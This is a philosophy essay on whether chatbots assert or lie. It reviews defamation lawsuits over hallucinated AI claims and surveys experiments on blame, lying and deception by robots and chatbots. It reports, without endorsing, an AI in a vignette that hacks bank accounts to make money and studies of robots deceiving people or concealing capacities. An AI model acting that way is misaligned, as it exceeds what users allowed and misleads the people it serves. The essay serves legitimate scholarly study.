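In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. The output included the false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the organisation. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that this was untrue. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

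The court gave three reasons, quoted at length in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output to state "actual facts". Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction and had seen repeated disclaimers. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that ChatGPT had also displayed warnings that it could not open the document he had linked to and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. Second, Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up, but the court replied that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

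Before the ruling, Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The comparison is good because the gossip still tells the story, even if the disclaimer stops the listener from believing it. If a notorious liar had told Riehl that Walters was accused of embezzlement, Riehl might not have believed it, but the liar would still have asserted it. The court's finding about Riehl is therefore weak evidence that nobody asserts anything through ChatGPT.

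OpenAI had argued more broadly. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, it suggested that outputs can never really be factual assertions because they are "probabilistic", and it pointed to terms of use that make users responsible for them. The court did not need to go that far. In considering fault, it asked what care a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would take, which treats the output as information the company must take care over. None of its three grounds depended on whose statement the output was. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that readers will remain so sceptical as people come to trust AI more. The Hamm court already thought that many consumers trust a computer's answers more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot otherwise.

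### Complaints and confessions

Two later cases against Google have survived motions to dismiss. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist Robby Starbuck complains of 22 outputs, including a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. Google assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so the court let the case proceed in July without deciding whether it can. James Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's summaries described him as serving a life sentence for three murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September, finding a dispute over whether a disclaimer had appeared. Neither ruling settles whether the outputs were Google's own statements, information it had to check or the results of a defective product.

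Both men say that they told Google about the problem and that the false claims continued. If so, people at the company knew about the problem, even though none of them wrote the sentences. How much they knew matters, because a person can know that a system has invented one crime without knowing that it will invent another. Starbuck's lawyers sent Google two letters before the outputs he is suing over, but the Delaware court had not seen the letters and did not know which falsehoods they identified.

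Starbuck also relies on output in which Google's AI allegedly "admitted" to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and to a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. Google objected that Starbuck's own complaint portrays the AI as unreliable. The alleged confession also tests the proxy view, because if the AI spoke for Google on every subject, Google would have confessed. It is much more plausible that nobody had authorized the AI to reveal the executives' motives, so its output on that subject was not Google's word, whether or not its answers to ordinary searches are.

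### Speech or product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the replies were speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

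If the replies were the company's own speech, the company would have a stronger claim to constitutional protection but would find it harder to deny having said those things to a child. A ruling that the replies were speech would not show that anyone had asserted anything, because the constitution also protects novels. The design claim does not require a speaker, because an app that never checks whether its users are children might be defective regardless of what its characters tell them.

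### Liability with and without a speaker

A California law of 2025 is similarly broad. DLA Piper explains that it bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule would also apply to a warehouse robot that injured someone, so it removes the excuse Aesthetify tried to use without implying that Aesthetify said anything.

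A court's reasoning supports the proxy view only if it depends on whose statement it was. The Munich court's main argument does, because it relies on the difference between Google's statements and those of the websites it links to. The Hamm court's main ground also depends on whose statement it was, but its alternative ground does not. Even the Munich ruling is compatible with saying that the AI made the statement and the law attributed it to Google, which a defender of quasi-assertion could accept.

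How much a ruling proves also depends on one's theory of assertion. A Gricean can say that a court only treated Google as if it had spoken, because a ruling cannot create the intention that assertion requires. On Nickel's account, however, legal norms partly determine when a computer speaks for someone. If companies and customers come to rely on rulings like the one from Hamm, those rulings could help make it true that a shop speaks through its chatbot.

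The headphones customer might still not get her refund. Under the test in *Moffatt*, she would have to show that she lost something by relying on the reply, which would be hard if the 30 days had already passed when she first asked. English law on misrepresentation would not obviously help her either. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, explains that misrepresentation requires a false statement by the other party or their agent that induces someone to enter into a contract, but the customer had already bought the headphones when she got the reply.

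## Experiments on whether people think machines assert and lie

The Munich court held that what Google's summary stated depended on how a reasonable audience would understand it. Psychologists and philosophers have begun to survey actual audiences, usually by giving people a short story, or vignette, and asking for their judgments about it. Most of these experiments are about lying or blame, and hardly any test who people think made a statement.

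### A robot at the reception desk

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave participants a story about a hotel receptionist called Ken. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced AI robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he replies, "The manager is currently not in the hotel." His reply is false in one version and accidentally true in another, where Mary has gone out on errands without his knowledge.

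The final sample was 333 people in the United States, who each read one of the four versions. They answered yes or no to whether Ken had lied and whether he had intended to deceive the guest, and rated how much blame he deserved from 1 to 7. The percentages for intention below follow from Kneer's regression results.

| Share who said that Ken | Employee, false statement | Robot, false statement | Employee, true statement | Robot, true statement |
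|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |

Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the employee, and blamed both more when the statement was false. Kneer concludes that people in this context apply the concept of lying to machines just as they do to humans.

The results for the false statement support this well, but those for the true one are less clear. The gap of 11 points in the first row was not statistically significant, but only 143 people read about a true statement, and a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of that size would require about 270 people in each group. The gap of 19 points in the second row was significant. Perhaps people were slightly less willing to call the robot deceitful when its statement was true and only its intentions could make it deceitful.

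The story also states that Ken, the robot, "knows" Mary's habits and "thinks" she is in her office, so participants don't have to decide whether a machine can think. The experiment therefore shows that people will call a machine a liar if they are told that it has beliefs and speaks against them, but not that they would think the headphones shop's chatbot has a belief about returns. If the chatbot did believe the 60-day claim, it was mistaken rather than lying.

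### What each account predicts

A theory of assertion could be correct even if most people disagreed with it. But if ordinary judgments are a rough guide to which theory is correct, they can help us choose between these accounts, which predict different judgments. On the proxy view, people should accept that the hotel told the guest Mary was out. Defenders of quasi-assertion would expect people to criticise a machine's statements by a standard specific to machines. Fictionalists would expect people to say "the robot lied" in conversation but to take it back when asked whether it literally lied, just as they would deny that Iago really lied to anyone.

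Kneer's experiment doesn't distinguish between these predictions. Participants could not answer that the hotel had spoken, and the human receptionist was presumably speaking for the hotel too, so equal verdicts about the receptionist and the robot are not evidence against the proxy view. Kneer also did not ask the 92 per cent whether they meant "lied" literally.

### Asking people to speak literally

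The closest thing to a test of the fictionalist's prediction is a study of whether people attribute knowledge to a robot. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer 2021) compared a person, a company and a robot that made the same decision. Kneer reports that participants said the robot knew what it was doing about as readily as they said this of the person and the company. Most participants rejected a weaker option that put "knowledge" in scare quotes.

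This counts against the idea that people use all such words about machines as make-believe. But it is only indirect evidence about assertion, since Bernard Williams thought that his machine could know when the aircraft leaves and still not be able to assert it. A fictionalist can also point out that the vignette was a story. Someone who has just read a detective novel will say that the butler knows where the knife is, without scare quotes, because in the novel he does. Participants may likewise have been reporting what was true in the story, which commits them to no view about the assistants on their own phones. Showing people a real conversation with a chatbot would avoid this problem.

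Other findings fit fictionalism better. Kneer cites work by Banks, who found that people reason about robots' minds much as they do about human minds, yet are unwilling to say outright that robots have minds. He also describes an experiment in which people accepted a machine's painting as art but denied that the machine had wanted to make a painting. So people who are willing to say that a robot knows or intends something in one setting may not be willing to say so in another.

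People's answers also depend on what they have recently heard about the technology. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos about language models, or none. Presenting the models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. A chatbot that introduces itself as a friendly assistant might have a similar effect, and an experimenter who calls the robot "Ken" and "he" may already have influenced the result.

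### Gate 42

People may hold machines to a different norm of assertion. According to the University of Graz, Kneer's research team ran a preliminary study in which more than 3,000 people imagined asking at an airport which gate their flight to Paris left from. The person at the counter answered "Gate 42". Depending on the version, that person knew the gate, guessed correctly, guessed wrongly, or gave that answer because the flight normally left from there.

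Most participants disliked the guesses, even the lucky one. They counted the exchange as successful if the person at the counter had a good reason for the answer about the gate, even if that answer was wrong. But from a chatbot, they accepted only correct and truthful information.

This is the best evidence so far that people hold machines to a separate standard, but the university gives no percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear. The finding also fits slightly awkwardly with Freiman and Miller's account, which ties the norm for a machine's output to the norm for human testimony in the same context. On that account, if the airport clerk may give a well-founded answer that turns out to be false, a chatbot at the same counter should be allowed to as well, unless "sufficiently similar" norms can differ this much. The stricter standard might not be a norm of assertion, since travellers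 also expect a departures board to be right and would not call it a success if it showed the wrong gate for a good reason.

The airline can connect its chatbot to the live list of gates, so it has less of an excuse when the chatbot relies on where the flight usually leaves from. This could lead people to judge the chatbot more strictly than the clerk, even though a defender of the proxy view might expect one standard because the same airline speaks through both. To find out whether people reason this way, the researchers would have to vary what the airline could have done.

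How people judge one another's assertions is also disputed. In experiments from 2018, Kneer found that participants tended to think people should assert some things that were false. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* replies that these experiments had a confound, a design flaw that could have produced the result by itself, and that people again required truth once follow-up studies removed it. If that is right, the standards for clerks and chatbots may be closer than the Gate 42 study suggests. *NIHAI*, a page about Kneer's project from the European humanities programme HERA, lists further comparisons of people and chatbots as still in preparation.

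### Who gets the blame

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked people directly about responsibility. Their 162 participants compared apologies from a chatbot that had got a booking time wrong, invented a citation or given sexist career advice. They also rated how far chatbots control, and are responsible for, their own decisions and the consequences, with an average rating of 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 7.

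About 39 per cent of the participants' explanations described chatbots as mere code that cannot act. In 31 per cent, participants mentioned the people in control, as in "The humans behind the AI are responsible", and 30 per cent said that a machine without consciousness or feelings cannot be morally accountable. The remark about humans sounds like the proxy view, but someone could also hold people responsible for a dangerous toaster without thinking that they speak through it. The category of people in control also included users, whom the proxy view seldom treats as the speakers. The experimenters did not ask participants who had given the wrong booking time.

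Participants sometimes praised a chatbot's apology for taking responsibility, which is odd if chatbots have almost no responsibility. A fictionalist could say that the character took responsibility, and a defender of quasi-assertion could say that the apology met a standard for apologies. Ashktorab and colleagues deliberately left this open, saying that the outputs might, strictly speaking, be quasi-apologies or just things that users can easily imagine to be apologies.

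People blame machines more readily when a story describes a particular harm. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), 50 people read about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. The effect size was 0.66, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. In a second experiment, with about 160 people, some read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts. Those participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47, an effect size of 0.96.

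Participants' judgments depended on who had chosen the hacking. The headphones shop told its chatbot to answer questions, and the chatbot came up with the figure "60", much as the AI in the first experiment found its own way to make money. So people might blame the chatbot more than the shop. If a user had instead dictated the sentence to the chatbot, people would probably blame the user. Carro and Lagnado also found that when the story included the developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause of the harm. They then rated the user as less of a cause, but their rating of the AI did not fall.

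None of this shows whether people think a company acts through its machine. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* by removing the AI as a party that could be blamed. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the checks, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

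If the jurors had thought of the AI as acting for its deployer, they would probably have shifted its share of the blame to the deployer when the AI was left out. But in 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI, at least part of that share went to the victim or the user. Much of this could be arithmetic, because dividing the AI's share in proportion to the other parties' shares raises all of them. In 26 of 95 cases, though, the deployer received less than its proportional share. One juror had put 10 per cent of the blame on the victim, 40 on the deployer, 35 on the user and 15 on the AI. Without the AI, the juror lowered the deployer's share to 30 per cent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

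This is a problem for the view that people naturally treat a machine's acts as its deployer's. It is a smaller problem for the proxy view of speech, because the jurors were assigning fault for harm, and the researchers had written two of the four stories so that the deployer had no part in causing it. A juror could think that a company made a statement and still find that the user had been more careless.

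Experiments on delegation have produced conflicting results about whether using a machine protects the person in charge from blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found signs that people judge someone more leniently after a bad outcome if she delegated the task to a machine rather than to another person. Kneer, Loi and Christen, in *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, found that people hold machines less responsible than human agents, but blame the supervisors of machines more than the supervisors of humans. The results may differ because a supervisor is supposed to keep watch, while somebody who delegates a task may reasonably stop thinking about it. A shop that replaces its clerks with a chatbot is partly delegating and partly supervising.

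When a robot deceives someone on purpose, people seem to turn their attention to whoever is behind it. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* gave 498 people one of three stories. In these, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, the robot either deceived someone about the outside world, concealed a capacity, or seemed to have one that it lacked. Participants also said whether they thought anybody else was involved. They approved least of the concealed capacity, and Brewer Gillham (2024) reports in *Will humans accept robots that can lie* that they tended to blame the unacceptable deceptions on the robot's developers or owners. This fits the proxy view, but someone can be involved in a deception without saying anything false. For example, a developer who hides a microphone in a robot deceives its owner even if the robot never produces a sentence.

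### Promises and labels

Research on promises mostly measures what people do after receiving one. Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, adapted an economic game to test whether people trust a robot differently from other partners when it makes them a promise. People could trust a robot's promise because they take it as a good sign of what the robot will do next, without supposing that the robot has committed itself to doing it.

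The same difficulty arises in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, where people exchanged messages with another person or a language-model agent before a game in which they could cooperate. They agreed to cooperate more often with agents designed to be fair than with other people, though the effect was small (0.20). They usually broke their promises, but less often with the fair agents than with two other kinds of agent. Experts classified the messages, so the results do not show whether the players thought the agents had promised anything.

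There is similarly little evidence on whether people change their minds about who said something when they learn that a machine wrote it. In research reported by PsyPost, conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as an AI. But people can be persuaded without knowing who is speaking, as they can be by an anonymous leaflet. If the headphones customer learned only at the counter that she had been typing to a chatbot, she might still believe the 60-day claim but change her mind about who had told her.

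### An experiment that would offer the shop as a speaker

None of these studies lets participants say that a company made the statement. The company in Stuart and Kneer's study made its own decision, and no machine spoke for it. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, participants could fault the deployer but not identify it as the speaker.

The headphones case could fill this gap. Each participant would see a screenshot of the 60-day reply from one of three sources: a human assistant on the shop's website, the shop's chatbot, or a general-purpose AI assistant unconnected with the shop. They would then rate their agreement with each of several sentences, so they could name more than one speaker. The sentences would include "The shop told her she had 60 days", "The chatbot told her she had 60 days" and "Nobody told her anything, although she read a false sentence".

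Participants who agreed that the chatbot had told her would then be asked whether this was literally true or just a way of talking. The same question would also cover a human assistant, a character in a play and a set of bathroom scales, to show how people use that option. Participants would separately say whether the shop should give the refund, because they might otherwise say "the shop told her" only to express sympathy with the customer. Half the participants would learn that the reply came from a machine only after giving their first answers.

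| Account | The shop's chatbot | The general-purpose assistant | After the question about literal truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy view | The shop told her | The shop did not tell her | People still say that the shop told her |
| Quasi-assertion | The chatbot's answer broke a standard for machines | The same, perhaps with a more lenient standard | People may qualify "told" but still criticise the answer |
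| Fictionalism | The chatbot told her | The chatbot told her | People withdraw "told" |

The comparison between the two machines is the most useful part because the model and the words on the screen would be the same. If people said that the shop had spoken in one case but not the other, the reason would have to be the shop's relation to the chatbot. The experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group, several times as many as Kneer's had, to reliably detect a difference between 50 and 60 per cent agreement.

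### How much ordinary usage can settle

People use the word "lie" loosely, which complicates even well-designed surveys. They say that their bathroom scales are lying, and experiments on human speakers have found that people also call a question a lie when it presupposes something the speaker believes to be false. So calling an output a lie doesn't commit anyone to the view that the machine asserted it. Researchers can use "deception" just as loosely. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT's "deceptive behaviour", a label that covers any false or misleading information it produces. Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse because participants can't answer that a robot lied only in a manner of speaking.

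If nearly everyone in the headphones experiment agreed that the shop had told the customer 60 days, the importance of that result would depend on what assertion is, as it does with a court ruling. Their agreement would not create the intention that a Gricean requires, or give a chatbot the interests that Butlin and Viebahn require.

What people think matters more to the proxy view, because Ludwig and Nickel hold that speaking for someone depends partly on practices that people accept. But a survey of customers would be incomplete evidence of that acceptance, because the shops would have to accept the practice too.
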